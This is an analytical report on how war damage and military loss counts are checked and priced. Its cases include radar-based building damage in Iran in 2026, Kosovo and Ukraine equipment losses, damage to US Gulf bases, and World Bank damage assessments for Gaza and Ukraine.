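| Average units per damaged building | Damaged units in 3,058 buildings | Red Crescent total compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,058 | 41 times |
| 5 | 15,290 | 8.2 times |
| 10 | 30,580 | 4.1 times |
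| 20 | 61,160 | 2.1 times |
| 41 | 125,378 | equal |

An average of 41 units per building is hard to believe, since the buildings must include detached houses and single shops. With a more plausible average of 10, the Red Crescent's total would still be four times too large. This explanation also assumes that every unit in a damaged building is damaged, which makes it look stronger than it is, because a missile may wreck only two flats in a block of twenty.

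The difference between broken windows and structural damage explains more. NIAC gives the Tehran municipality's breakdown of damaged homes by severity:

| Damage to homes in Tehran | Homes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as broken windows | 32,643 | 82.5% |
| Moderate, needing stabilisation | 5,133 | 13.0% |
| Needing structural reinforcement | 825 | 2.1% |
| Destroyed | 984 | 2.5% |
| Total | 39,585 | 100% |

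The municipality recorded 649 impact points in the city, so on average each impact destroyed one or two homes and caused minor damage to about 50 others. A blast can break windows all along a street without changing the radar echo from any of its buildings.

The two counts can also be compared more closely for Tehran. Bloomberg's 21% civilian share comes to about 591 buildings, and the municipality counted 67 times as many damaged homes. Excluding homes with only minor damage leaves 6,942, or about 12 per building, which is an ordinary size for an apartment block. Counting only homes that need reinforcement or rebuilding gives 1,809, or about 3 per building. The radar and municipal figures can therefore both be roughly right. But this is a weak test, because if anything from 3 to 12 homes per building is plausible, the municipality's figures are consistent with anywhere from about 150 to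 2,300 damaged civilian buildings, depending on which damage grades are included.

The radar method may also miss small strikes on large buildings. In Gaza, the researchers counted a building as damaged only if flagged pixels covered at least 99% of its footprint. Suppose they kept that rule for Iran, and a missile wrecked one end of a hall that exactly filled a row of three 40-metre pixels. If only one pixel was flagged, the hall would not count as damaged. The method could also miss a residential tower with a few burnt-out flats, while the Red Crescent would register each flat. Nobody has published an estimate of how often this happened.

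Some damage is in areas where the radar method cannot work, such as farmland and sparse settlement. In Gaza, these areas contained 14% of all buildings. The share in Iran is unknown, but the ground count includes much damage outside the big cities. The western provinces of Kermanshah, Kurdistan and Ilam have 28,665 damaged homes, more than a quarter of the national total, and villages there may be difficult to monitor by radar.

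The method's results in Gaza give a rough idea of how many damaged buildings it could have missed in Iran. In Gaza, it found 75% of UNOSAT's damage points over the whole study, but only 45% in the first survey of the war. Assuming no false alarms, the true number of damaged buildings in Iran would be about 10,200 at 75% recall or 17,000 at 45%. The lower recall may be the better guide, since the Iran war was short and the damage scattered. Even at that rate, missed buildings would explain only a factor of about two.

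False alarms, by contrast, make the count too high. At the pre-war Gaza rate of 1.2%, a million intact buildings would produce 12,000 false alarms, more than the 7,645 buildings counted as damaged in Iran. The actual rate must have been much lower, perhaps because the researchers used stricter settings. But without a measured rate for Iran, nobody can say how many of the counted buildings were really damaged. The count is a minimum only if the method missed more damaged buildings than it raised false alarms.

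The larger count also comes from bodies with an interest in the result. NIAC classes the Red Crescent, the Tehran municipality and the housing ministry as official Iranian sources, and Iran's government had reason to emphasise civilian harm. The count relies partly on people reporting their own damage, and owners who hope for help with repairs have reason to report even a cracked window. No independent body has fully audited it. Still, the authorities put more than four fifths of Tehran's damaged homes in the lightest grade, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to exaggerate the damage.

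The official figures are also somewhat inconsistent. Iran's Housing Foundation put the number of completely destroyed homes at 1,246 nationwide, but Tehran's 984 destroyed homes and the 433 that NIAC lists for demolition in Ilam, Kurdistan and Lorestan add up to 1,417. The sources may have used different dates, or some may have counted homes that were still standing but beyond repair. NIAC also gives two totals for damaged homes in Tehran, 46,623 and about 40,000. These discrepancies suggest the totals are approximate, but they are far too small to explain a sixteenfold gap.

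### How others reported the radar count

Reports that repeated the radar count mostly kept the words "at least" but often left out the method's limits. L'Orient Today's *US-Israeli strikes in Iran* (2026) kept "at least" in its text and credited the Oregon researchers, although its headline credited Bloomberg. It mentioned that the study used radar images, but not that radar misses minor damage or works poorly over farmland. It also cited the municipality for a claim that more than 39,000 homes in Tehran had been "severely damaged", although the municipality had graded the damage to most of them as minor.

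*Satellite Data Show Scale of US-Israeli Damage on Iran*, from the investor news service AllMind AI, kept "at least" but treated the count as evidence of a broader decline in Iran's "domestic operating environment". A count of damaged buildings cannot show such a decline without information on what the buildings were used for and whether they are still usable.

NIAC explained the difference between the two counts more fully than either outlet, noting that radar detects only significant structural change and that most of the Red Crescent's units had minor damage. But it also presented both numbers as more certain than their producers had. It said the 7,645 buildings had "confirmed structural damage", whereas the lab had generated its results automatically and called them preliminary. NIAC also attributed part of the undercount to Planet's restrictions. The radar count used Sentinel-1 data,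 so those restrictions would have made it harder to check the results but would not have affected how they were produced.

The larger number, the Red Crescent's total, gained authority in a similar way. NIAC listed it under the heading "UN-Verified Housing Damage" and wrote that the UN office OCHA had validated it. But the OCHA text that NIAC quotes only attributes the estimate to the Red Crescent. NIAC's own summary table places the total in its lower tier of evidence, which is for official claims without a full independent audit.

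NIAC also described the destruction as about 15 times greater than in the twelve-day war of June 2025, when the government counted 9,134 damaged homes. The Red Crescent's figure of 100,000 damaged homes is about 11 times that number. A ratio near 15 requires about 135,000 homes, the top of NIAC's range. Neither ratio measures how much more destruction there was, because both compare numbers of damaged homes and most of those in 2026 had only minor damage.

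### Checking the count after the images returned

The images released in July made it possible to test the radar count, but no such test appears to have been published by early December 2026. A ground survey or UN assessment that would show whether the count is accurate may exist but have gone unnoticed. A BBC News analysis, described by Israel National News, concentrated on the areas around Isfahan and Bushehr. It found extensive damage at missile stores, naval bases and other military sites. At one air base, at least 60 facilities appeared heavily damaged. The analysis did not compare these findings with the radar map, so it provides no estimate of the map's precision or recall.

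A proper test would need two samples. Analysts could measure precision by examining a few hundred randomly chosen buildings that the radar method flagged. Recall is harder to measure, because damaged buildings are so rare in Iran that a random sample of unflagged buildings might contain none. They could instead examine every building within a fixed distance of a sample of Tehran's 649 recorded impact points. This would measure recall near known strikes, but not near strikes that the municipality left out, which could well include many on military sites.

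Some of the best pictures available to reporters without US images came from Iran, which raised the question of whether they were genuine. Before using Iranian images to examine damage at US bases, *The Washington Post* overlaid them on older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones. The comparisons suggested that the Iranian images were genuine. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that recent Planet images would have allowed a more precise analysis and full confidence that the pictures were real.

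Even with sharp images, analysts could check only part of the Red Crescent's total. They could look for the homes that the authorities listed as destroyed, but they could not count the tens of thousands with broken windows. Inspectors with access to the official registers would have to check those on the ground, and they would find less evidence as windows are repaired.

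## Kosovo, Ukraine and the Gulf: checking counts of military losses

Counts of military equipment losses are harder to check than counts of damaged houses, because armies remove wrecks and set out decoys. A damaged house stays in place until somebody repairs or clears it, so an inspector can often check the count months later. In the disputed case of Kosovo, the wartime claim differed widely from the results of a later search for wrecks.

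### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the spring of 1999 to force its army and police out of Kosovo. Most NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, so pilots had to look for tanks among woods and villages from that height. On 10 June, as the bombing stopped, the Pentagon announced large losses of Yugoslav armour. NATO reviewed the evidence over the summer and published lower figures in September. In May 2000 *Newsweek* reported a much lower count by a US Air Force team that had searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter.

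| Source | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | about 120 | about 220 | up to 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Air Force search, reported in 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The search team found evidence for 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO had listed as confirmed, or about 8%. Yugoslavia reported losing 13 tanks, close to the team's figure, although its army had reason to report a low number.

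Decoys explain part of the gap. According to *Newsweek*, Yugoslav troops made dummy guns from logs and old truck wheels, and a dummy missile launcher from the metal-lined paper used for milk cartons. They protected one bridge by building a fake one nearby out of plastic sheeting, and NATO pilots "destroyed" the fake many times.

Double counting can inflate the number of reported kills as much as decoys do. A burnt-out tank still looks like a tank from high up, so a second pilot may attack it the next day and report another kill. If NATO had destroyed 30 tanks and pilots had reported each one twice, there would have been 60 reports. Another 20 hits on decoys and 40 near misses mistaken for hits would have brought the total to 120, four times the true number, even if every pilot had reported honestly.

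NATO's reviewers knew about both problems. They compared pilots' reports with cockpit video, images and interviews, and removed the decoys and repeat strikes they could identify. But they counted successful hits, and a tank that has been hit may be repairable. In its January 2000 report to Congress, the Pentagon conceded that the review did not show how badly the strikes had damaged their targets.

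John Corley, the US general who led the review, argued that wrecks were only one kind of evidence. Yugoslav forces controlled the ground until they withdrew, so they could have removed wrecks before investigators arrived, weeks after the last strikes. The team had also found 12 self-propelled guns, which look much like tanks from the air, so a pilot who reported one as a tank had still hit a real military vehicle.

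Corley's argument is stronger for artillery than for tanks. A mortar fits in the back of a truck, but moving a burnt-out 40-tonne tank takes heavy equipment and time. The figures are consistent with this, as NATO's September count was about 19 times the search team's for artillery and mortars, but less than 7 times for tanks. The search gives a minimum, and the number of tanks destroyed was probably closer to 14 than to the 120 first announced. For artillery, neither NATO's count nor the search team's is a good guide to the number destroyed.

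### One photograph per vehicle in Ukraine

Oryx, a website founded by the Dutch researchers Stijn Mitzer and Joost Oliemans, counts lost military equipment from photographs and videos rather than pilots' reports. Its volunteers have collected these images, mostly from social media, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They identify each item's model and owner, and class it as destroyed, damaged, abandoned or captured. Every entry links to a picture, so anyone can dispute it.

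Before adding an entry, the volunteers check whether they have already listed the same vehicle from an image taken at another angle. They compare markings, turret position, damage patterns and surroundings. If one army captures a vehicle and later loses it, Oryx lists it only as a loss for the original owner. The volunteers leave out small arms, civilian vehicles and equipment whose owner they can't establish.

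The count is roughly a lower bound, because some losses are never photographed. It can still include errors in the other direction: a few duplicates get through, a tank may be attributed to the wrong army because both use the same Soviet designs, and some vehicles listed as damaged or abandoned go back into service. These errors are probably much smaller than the number of unphotographed losses.

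The gap between claimed and confirmed losses depends first on the type of equipment and, as in Kosovo, is widest for artillery. Tanks are large, fight near the front and are often filmed by drones. Guns fire from many kilometres back, where only the side that lost them is likely to see the wrecks. By February 2025 Ukraine's general staff claimed that Russia had lost more than 23,000 artillery systems, while Oryx had pictures of fewer than 2,000. Ukraine's claim for tanks was less than three times Oryx's count.

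The count also depends on where and when losses occur. When Ukrainian troops retook much of Kharkiv region in September 2022, they could walk among abandoned Russian vehicles and photograph them. An army that is losing ground can't do this. Pictures may also surface months late, which makes losses in the latest weeks look too low. Oryx also excludes motorcycles and ordinary cars, which Russian troops began to use in attacks, so a fall in its monthly count need not mean that losses fell.

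A comparison of the two armies' losses is therefore less reliable than either list alone. Suppose volunteers have photographed 3,000 lost tanks on one side and 1,000 on the other, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the pictures cover 75% of the first side's losses and 50% of the second's, the true numbers are 4,000 and 2,000, and the ratio is 2 to 1.

### Estimating the losses that nobody photographed

Ukraine's claims for Russian tanks have moved further away from the photographs each year.

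| Date | Russian tanks on Oryx's list | Russian tanks claimed by Ukraine | Claim divided by list |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | about 1,750 | about 3,400 | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | about 2,800 | about 6,500 | 2.3 |
| February 2025 | about 3,700 | about 10,200 | 2.8 |

Russia's supply of tanks gives a rough way to judge whether the photographs understated losses more than the claims overstated them. Russia began the invasion with about 3,000 tanks in active units. Volunteers who count vehicles in satellite images of Russian storage yards estimate that about 4,000 more had left storage by early 2025, and factories had built several hundred new ones. Of that total of roughly 7,500, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, estimated that nearly 3,000 were still in service, which leaves about 4,500 lost.

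By this arithmetic, Oryx's list included about four fifths of the lost tanks, and Ukraine's claim was larger than Russia's entire supply. The claim may still be based on real hits. Ukrainian troops may report a tank they hit and saw burn, and Russian mechanics may repair it before it is hit again. But 10,200 cannot be the number of tanks Russia has permanently lost. The estimate of 4,500 is also rough, since tanks taken from storage may be in repair yards.

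Russia's claims fail the same test by a wider margin. By early 2023 its defence ministry said it had destroyed more than 380 Ukrainian aircraft, about three times the number of combat aircraft Ukraine had when the invasion began. Decoys may have inflated such claims, as in Kosovo. Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers, and in 2022 Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at the copies.

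Statisticians have a more formal method, capture–recapture, which biologists use to count fish. It needs two independent lists of the same losses:

estimated total = (items on list A × items on list B) ÷ items on both lists

Estimating Ukraine's total tank losses from the overlap between two volunteer lists would give too low a figure. The lists draw on the same social media channels, which makes the overlap too large, and a tank that nobody photographed can't appear on either list. If list A has 3,000 tanks, list B has 2,500 and 2,400 appear on both, the estimated total is 3,125. The two lists together contain 3,100, so they would wrongly appear almost complete.

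### Matching pictures by computer

Software can help to find vehicles in images, identify their models and recognise repeat sightings. Finding vehicles is the most developed of these uses. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that its Avengers system, which analyses video from drones and fixed cameras, was spotting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. At that rate it would spot more than 600,000 in a year. Most of these must be repeat sightings of the same vehicles, so the figure is very weak evidence of the size of Russia's forces, let alone its losses.

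Removing repeats is difficult for the same reason as finding rare damage. If 5,000 wrecks are each photographed twice, the 10,000 photographs form nearly 50 million pairs, of which only 5,000 show the same wreck. A program that recognises 90% of the true pairs and wrongly matches one in 100,000 of the others would find 4,500 true pairs and about 500 false ones. The 500 pairs it missed would add 500 wrecks to the count and the false matches would remove about 500, so the total would be almost right. If it wrongly matched one in 10,000, it would make about 5,000 false matches, more than the true ones, and would merge so many different wrecks that the count would be far too low.

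Comparing only photographs from the same area and week would cut the number of pairs from 50 million to about 500,000 if the collection divided evenly into 100 such groups. But this depends on correct dates and places, which social media posts often lack. A program's score for naming tank models would not measure errors in matching photographs. A useful test would use pictures of burnt and broken vehicles, report false matches and missed matches separately, and compare the resulting total with a hand-checked count.

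### Outside counts of damage to US bases

In the Gulf in 2026, outsiders published their counts months before the US government did. By the end of April the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had assessed that Iran hit more than 100 targets on 11 bases, according to Antiwar.com's *Iran Caused Far More Damage to US Bases*. On 6 May *The Washington Post* published a count of 228 damaged items at 15 sites, made up of 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment. The Express Tribune's *Iranian strikes damaged 228 US military sites in Middle East* (2026) noted that Bahrain and Kuwait were hit most, but its headline mistakenly calls the 228 damaged items sites.

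The *Post*'s reporters examined images by eye, mainly ones that Iran had released to advertise its successes. After checking that these were genuine, they searched older Planet images separately and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian images did not show, according to CJR.

Those ten structures, which only the separate search found, could be used in a capture–recapture estimate of the total. About 207 structures came from the Iranian images. If the search also found 90 of those, it found 100 in all, and the estimated total is 207 × 100 ÷ 90, or 230. If it found only 10 of them, it found 20 in all, and the estimate is 207 × 20 ÷ 10, or 414. The published accounts of the method do not give the number of structures found by both. Planet was also withholding images taken after 9 March, so the search could provide little information about later strikes.

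The Pentagon's inspector general published the first official accounting on 14 September. It covers April to June but evidently includes some earlier losses, since it counts tankers hit in March. According to *The Pentagon admits that Iranian strikes damaged and destroyed hundreds of buildings* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, the accounting records damage to hundreds of buildings and other structures at US bases in eight countries, from Kuwait to Oman, and to dozens of aircraft and drones.

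The official account supports the *Post* on the scale of the damage and shows that earlier official statements had left most of it out. It does not confirm the *Post*'s figure of 217, because "hundreds" would fit a true total of 230 or of 900. Without an official list of buildings, nobody can calculate the precision or recall of the *Post*'s count. The periods also differ, since the *Post*'s count stops in early May and the official account runs to the end of June.

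Some later evidence suggests that the outside counts were too low. Israel National News summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found far more damage at the US Navy base in Bahrain than officials had disclosed, and strikes on more than 20 other US facilities. Two days after the official report, ABC News' *Photos show extensive damage to US Middle East bases* (2026) included photographs and videos of severe damage. Ground pictures like these can show interior damage that the *Post*'s reporters could not have seen from above.

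Overhead images show even less about whether a base still works. Bahrain had been the US Navy's main supply hub for the Gulf, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war cost US $33.4 billion, inspector general report finds* quotes the official account that commanders moved this work elsewhere after Iran attacked. The *Journal* found that some facilities in Bahrain were completely unusable. In March *The New York Times* had described many of the region's 13 bases as "all but uninhabitable", and troops had mostly left because the bases were so exposed. A count of ruined structures omits barracks that are undamaged but empty, even though the army has lost the use of them.

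Estimates of the repair bill differ because they cover different things. The American Enterprise Institute estimated at least $5 billion for the bases, excluding some of the destroyed radars and weapons. The *Journal* reported about $400 million for rebuilding damaged structures, apparently in Bahrain alone. The Pentagon's May estimate of $29 billion for the whole war excluded damage to bases, according to Korte (2026).

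### Aircraft that satellites could not count

Satellite images were a poor guide to aircraft losses because many of the aircraft came down in Iran or at sea. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, compiled the best public list from documents in May, counting 42 aircraft lost or damaged. The Aviationist's *Congressional Report on Operation Epic Fury Lists 42 U.S. Aircraft Damaged* (2026) stressed that the researchers had only public information and that the list had notable omissions. In September the inspector general gave a total of more than 50, covering losses to the end of June.

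The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) shows that the list had grown to 81 by 5 October. Some of the additions came from new fighting, including a September strike on a base in Jordan, and others were losses that had taken longer to become public. The inspector general is the only source for six helicopters, including four small attack helicopters that US forces destroyed themselves during rescue operations.

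MQ-9 Reaper drones make up 45 of the 81, a figure that comes from three unnamed US officials who told a reporter "at least 45". The May list appears to have had 24 Reapers, judging by the dates of the other entries. Because these drones carry no crew, their losses often go unannounced, and outsiders are likely to learn of them late.

The total of 81 also combines very different events, so it doesn't show how many aircraft Iran shot down. It includes eight F-15 fighters that suffered light damage in Jordan and soon flew again. It also includes nine aircraft lost to American or allied action: three F-15s that friendly fire brought down over Kuwait, two transport aircraft that US forces deliberately destroyed, and the four small helicopters.

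### Seven tankers or twelve

News outlets drew different totals from the inspector general's report. The Stochastic Parrot's *Seven Tankers or Twelve, 417 Wounded or 800* (2026), an automated audit by language models, compared the coverage in 18 outlets. The Associated Press and The Hill reported seven KC-135 refuelling aircraft damaged or destroyed, while NBC News and The Jerusalem Post reported twelve.

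Double counting would explain this. The Associated Press wrote that the seven *included* five that Iran had hit on the ground in Saudi Arabia, so adding those five again gives twelve. The Congressional Research Service's sources support the lower number. They report two aircraft in an incident on 12 March, one of which crashed in Iraq, and five damaged on the ground in Saudi Arabia. NBC may have had another basis for its figure, but the October list still has seven.

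Other differences come from dates and definitions. The count of 417 wounded stops at 30 June, and the higher counts of 750 and more than 800 probably include later casualties. Some outlets put damage to embassies and other diplomatic posts at $184 million, while USA Today put it at $208 million. NBC reported $184 million in damage plus $25 million for construction delays, which explains the difference apart from rounding.

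When figures conflict, the number of outlets reporting each one is a poor guide to which is right. Fortune and Newsday's *US watchdog tallies Iran war's hit to weapons stockpiles, military bases* (2026) carried the same Associated Press story, so they count as one reading of the report. The automated audit helped spot the disagreements, but it also made errors. Its checking software could locate only 17 of 19 quoted passages in the sources. The audit also left the tanker dispute unresolved, although the sentence it quoted from the Associated Press contained the likely explanation.

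## Gaza and Ukraine: turning damage counts into money

Donors, courts and negotiators work in dollars, so they need damage counts converted into money. The World Bank, the UN and the EU do this with a joint method, the rapid damage and needs assessment, which they have used in Gaza and, with the Ukrainian government, in Ukraine. Radar and satellite analysis supplies part of the count of damaged assets. People, rather than a trained model, choose the damage grades, the prices and the expected date of recovery.

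For physical damage, the calculation is a multiplication:

damage = number of assets × share damaged × degree of damage × unit cost

The degree of damage is the fraction of an asset that estimators treat as lost. The unit cost is the pre-war price of replacing the asset.

### Pricing one neighbourhood

In an invented Gaza neighbourhood of 1,000 buildings with two homes each, analysts find that 70% of the buildings are damaged, in roughly the mix of damage grades that UN-Habitat's *Gaza Urban Profile* (2026) gives for the whole territory in October 2025. According to ESCWA, in spring 2024 UNOSAT counted every home in a destroyed building, 80% of those in a severely damaged one and 20% of those in a moderately damaged one. Where Palestinian statistics gave no number of homes for a location, UNOSAT interpolated one.

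| Grade | Buildings | Homes in them | Share counted | Damaged homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 500 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Severely damaged | 70 | 140 | 80% | 112 |
| Moderately damaged | 130 | 260 | 20% | 52 |
| Total | 700 | 1,400 | | 1,164 |

At $50,000 per home, the damage comes to $58.2 million.

Under the higher weights that UNOSAT had adopted by July 2025 (up to 100% for severe damage and 50% for moderate), the neighbourhood would have 1,270 damaged homes, at a cost of $63.5 million. If every building in Gaza held the same number of homes, the 2024 weights would have lowered UNOSAT's October 2025 estimate from 320,622 damaged homes to about 284,000. At $50,000 per home, the newer weights would add about $1.8 billion to the estimated cost.

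The joint assessments use a different rule for the degree of damage, set out in the World Bank, EU and UN's *Gaza and West Bank Interim Rapid Damage and Needs Assessment* (2025). An asset with more than 40% structural damage counts as a total loss. Damage of 20–40% counts as 40% of the replacement cost, and damage of 10–20%, such as broken windows or doors, counts as 20%. A home that would cost $50,000 to replace therefore adds $20,000 to the total if it is judged 39% damaged and $50,000 if it is judged 41% damaged, though nobody looking from above could see that difference in damage. Estimators also have to avoid discounting twice. If they counted only 20% of the homes in a moderately damaged building and then priced those at 40% of replacement cost, they would value the damage at 8% of the building's replacement cost.

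### Which error moves the total most

The inputs are multiplied, so a 10% error in any of them changes the total by 10%. The inputs likely to have the largest percentage errors therefore matter most to the total. The table varies one input at a time and holds the others constant.

| Input | Low value | High value | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buildings | 800 | 1,200 | $46.6–69.8 million |
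| Share of buildings damaged | 60% | 80% | $49.9–66.5 million |
| Homes counted as damaged | only those in destroyed buildings | all those in damaged buildings | $50.0–70.0 million |
| Cost per home | $36,000 | $66,000 | $41.9–76.8 million |

The range for buildings matches the spread among published building lists for Gaza, which run from 220,000 to 330,000 buildings. The range for cost per home assumes an average home of 90 to 110 square metres and a cost of $400 to $600 per square metre. Under these assumptions, the cost per home affects the total most. Errors in it are also the least likely to average out, because estimators apply similar prices across the territory, whereas they grade some buildings too high and others too low.

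An error in the number of buildings may not matter. UNOSAT's analysts mark damaged buildings directly, so they don't need the total to count them. And if the number of homes comes from a census, a longer list of buildings only lowers the average number of homes per building. Figures for Gaza's pre-war housing stock differ by less than 3%, from 472,660 homes in the 2025 assessment to 485,361 in OCHA's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot* (2026) for July.

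Damage that analysts cannot see could affect the total as much as price does. If analysts missed 26.8% of damaged buildings, as happened at one site in Haiti, the neighbourhood would have 956 damaged buildings instead of 700, and the bill would be about $80 million.

In early 2024, the choice of damage count affected the estimated cost more than anything in the table. ESCWA's report gives three figures for damaged homes in Gaza: 128,904 from UNOSAT, 253,930 from combining radar with Palestinian statistics, and 360,000 from the Palestinian authorities. At $50,000 per home, these come to $6.4 billion, $12.7 billion and $18 billion. The counts date from late January to late April, which explains some of the spread but not all of it, since UNOSAT's early-April count is the lowest but not the earliest. The main difference is in which homes count as damaged. The authorities included every partly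 damaged home, and pricing all of those at full replacement cost would greatly overstate the damage.

### From damage to losses and needs

Estimating losses requires a forecast of recovery as well as a count of damaged buildings. About 30% of homes in Gaza were not owned by the people living in them. If 30% of the neighbourhood's 1,164 damaged homes were rented out at $200 a month, landlords would lose $2.5 million over three years without rebuilding. The loss would fall to $1.7 million if a third of the homes returned to use after one year and another third after two. Estimators call this schedule a recovery calendar, and they must write one for each sector without knowing when the war will end.

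Needs also depend on policy. The 2025 assessment states that full compensation for housing would be unaffordable, so it budgets for a core home of 60 square metres per family, whatever the size of the home they lost. If building costs had risen to $700 per square metre, a family that lost a $50,000 home would add $42,000 to the needs. This helps explain why Gaza's housing needs, at $15.2 billion, were lower than its housing damage, at $15.8 billion.

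In most other sectors, needs exceed damage. Estimators use current prices rather than pre-war ones and add allowances for difficult transport, risk, better building standards, and work such as clearing explosives. The estimates also include the cost of staff, medical supplies and other things a building needs to provide services.

### Three assessments of Gaza

The joint teams have published three sets of figures for Gaza. The World Bank, EU and UN's *Gaza Strip Interim Damage Assessment* (2024) gave preliminary estimates of physical damage only. The estimated damage was $18.5 billion, or 97% of the combined 2022 GDP of Gaza and the West Bank (World Bank, 2024). The United Nations (2026) summarised the final assessment, which covers damage up to the ceasefire of October 2025.

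| | To January 2024 | To October 2024 | To October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | $18.5 billion | $29.9 billion | $35.2 billion |
| Losses | not estimated | $19.1 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Needs | not estimated | $53.2 billion | $71.4 billion |
| Housing damage | $13.3 billion | $15.8 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Commerce and industry damage | $1.7 billion | $5.9 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Transport damage | $0.4 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
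| Homes affected | 290,820 | 292,000 | 371,888 |

The estimated cost of housing damage rose by 19% between January and October 2024, although the number of damaged homes hardly changed. The estimators kept their pre-war prices for assets they had already assessed, so the increase probably came from more severe damage. They note that repeated attacks in the same places had completely destroyed buildings that were previously only partly destroyed.

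The sources describe the homes inconsistently, which makes this change harder to interpret. Al Jazeera's *Gaza infrastructure damages estimated at $18.5bn in UN-World Bank report* (2024) describes the 290,820 homes as damaged or destroyed. The 2025 assessment refers to the "destruction" of 292,000, while a World Bank, EU and UN summary of the same assessment describes them as "destroyed or damaged". Dividing the cost of housing damage by the number of homes gives about $45,700, $54,100 and $48,400 per home for the three dates. The last figure may be lower than the second because the final count included more homes with light damage.

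New fighting explains only part of the rise in total damage. The 2025 assessment also had a wider scope, and its transport figure was seven times the earlier one, which may partly reflect a fuller count of roads. Two estimates fell. Cultural heritage damage went from $319 million to $120 million after the team excluded sites with uncertain coordinates and assets that were not heritage, and environmental damage went from $411 million to $92 million because the team counted debris removal under losses instead. Together these reductions equal less than 3% of the original total.

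Estimated education losses fell from $3.2 billion to $2.4 billion between the second and third assessments, although children had missed another year of school. The estimators must have changed their method or their forecast. Needs rose by 34% while damage rose by 18%. More than a third of the extra needs came from agriculture and food, where needs rose from $4.2 billion to $10.5 billion. That sum includes emergency food aid, which has little to do with the number of greenhouses destroyed.

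Gaza's government claimed a far higher figure of more than $33 billion in direct damage to 15 sectors in 2025 alone (Yeni Şafak, *Gaza government*, 2026). The joint assessments put the increase between October 2024 and October 2025 at $5.3 billion. The periods differ by under three months, so the government probably counted some things that the joint teams class as losses, or used much higher prices.

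### What was measured in Gaza and what was assumed

In the 2025 assessment, the World Bank, EU and UN used high-resolution images and radar to count damaged assets and check them against pre-war conditions. Palestinian ministries and UN agencies with staff in Gaza supplied ground data, and the team also drew on social media and anonymised phone records. Unit costs came mostly from tenders, contractors' rates and official prices, which engineers and quantity surveyors collected for more than 500 kinds of work.

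The loss estimates depend most on assumptions. The team had no baseline data for losses, so it built a set of some 300 variables and allowed sector estimates to use proxies or comparisons with other countries. Some of the results are hard to interpret. The assessment puts the health sector's lost productivity at $2.7 billion and links it to more than 1,700 missing health workers, or about $1.6 million per worker if the figure includes nothing else. Another $3.2 billion covers the increased burden of disease and injury. These sums put a monetary value on harm to people and don't represent hospital charges.

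The final assessment, the World Bank, EU and UN's *Rapid Damage and Needs Assessment, Gaza Strip, April 2026* (2026), recommends detailed field studies for each sector. *Integrated National Damage Assessment System* (2026), by AIOCP, an Arab construction organisation working in Gaza, describes a housing survey that had already started in January 2026 with 120 engineers in 60 teams. The engineers judge whether each home's columns, beams and load-bearing walls are sound and grade the home accordingly. Software described as artificial intelligence helps check their entries.

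This survey could test both the satellite grades and the 40% rule, since engineers can see whether a building with an intact roof has cracked columns. By the end of March the teams had not surveyed Rafah, where the organisation relied on aerial images. If the teams reach the less damaged districts first, their early results will understate the damage to Gaza as a whole.

### Ukraine's fifth assessment

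Inspectors can reach most of Ukraine, and the joint teams have repeated the calculation there five times. The World Bank, Government of Ukraine, EU and UN (2026) report all the results.

| Damage up to | Damage | Losses | Needs over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $97 billion | $252 billion | $349 billion |
| February 2023 | $135 billion | $289 billion | $411 billion |
| December 2023 | $152 billion | $499 billion | $486 billion |
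| December 2024 | $176.1 billion | $588.8 billion | $524 billion |
| December 2025 | $195.1 billion | $666.7 billion | $587.7 billion |

Damage is valued at pre-February 2022 prices and needs at December 2025 prices, with additions for inflation, insurance and better standards. Higher building costs therefore raise the needs estimate even in a month without strikes.

The losses in every assessment include 18 months of forecasts. In the first, only three months had passed since the invasion, so 18 of the 21 months were forecast. The fifth assessment describes its total as 64 months of actual losses plus 18 projected, but only 46 months had passed. The 64 evidently already includes the 18 projected months, and the fourth assessment's figure of 52 months contains the same error. Dividing the fifth assessment's total by 82 months, as its description implies, gives a monthly average of $8.1 billion,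 while dividing by 64 gives $10.4 billion.

Estimated losses rose by $210 billion between February and December 2023. Ten more months of war at the earlier average of $9.6 billion a month would have added $96 billion. More than half of the increase must therefore come from worse conditions or revised estimates.

### The Kyiv School of Economics

*Report on Damages to Infrastructure* (July 2026), by Andrienko, Goriunov and colleagues at the Kyiv School of Economics, puts the damage up to February 2026 at $197.5 billion. The school has tracked war damage with Ukrainian ministries since 2022. The report covers only damage, so its total corresponds to the joint assessment's $195.1 billion damage figure, not to the assessment's figures for losses or needs.

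The two totals differ by about 1%, but their closeness is weak evidence that either is right. Both use the World Bank's method and data from the same ministries, and the Kyiv School helped to prepare the joint assessment. Timing could account for the gap, since the Kyiv School's total covers roughly two more months and damage in the joint series grew by about $1.6 billion a month in 2025.

The two estimates may be close only by chance. The Kyiv School's total includes $12.2 billion for education, up from $7.3 billion in its previous report, but the amounts listed for each type of school and university add up to only $7.2 billion. Either the list omits $5 billion of damage or the education figure is wrong. Using the lower figure would reduce the Kyiv School's total to $192.5 billion, putting it below the joint assessment instead of above it.

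Apartment buildings make up 15% of the 416,000 damaged residential buildings but 80% of the $65.9 billion in housing damage, because the average damage is about $840,000 for an apartment building and $37,000 for a house. A satellite map that counts every building equally is therefore a poor guide to how the monetary damage is distributed. Missing 1% of the damaged apartment buildings would lower the total by as much as missing about 14,000 damaged houses.

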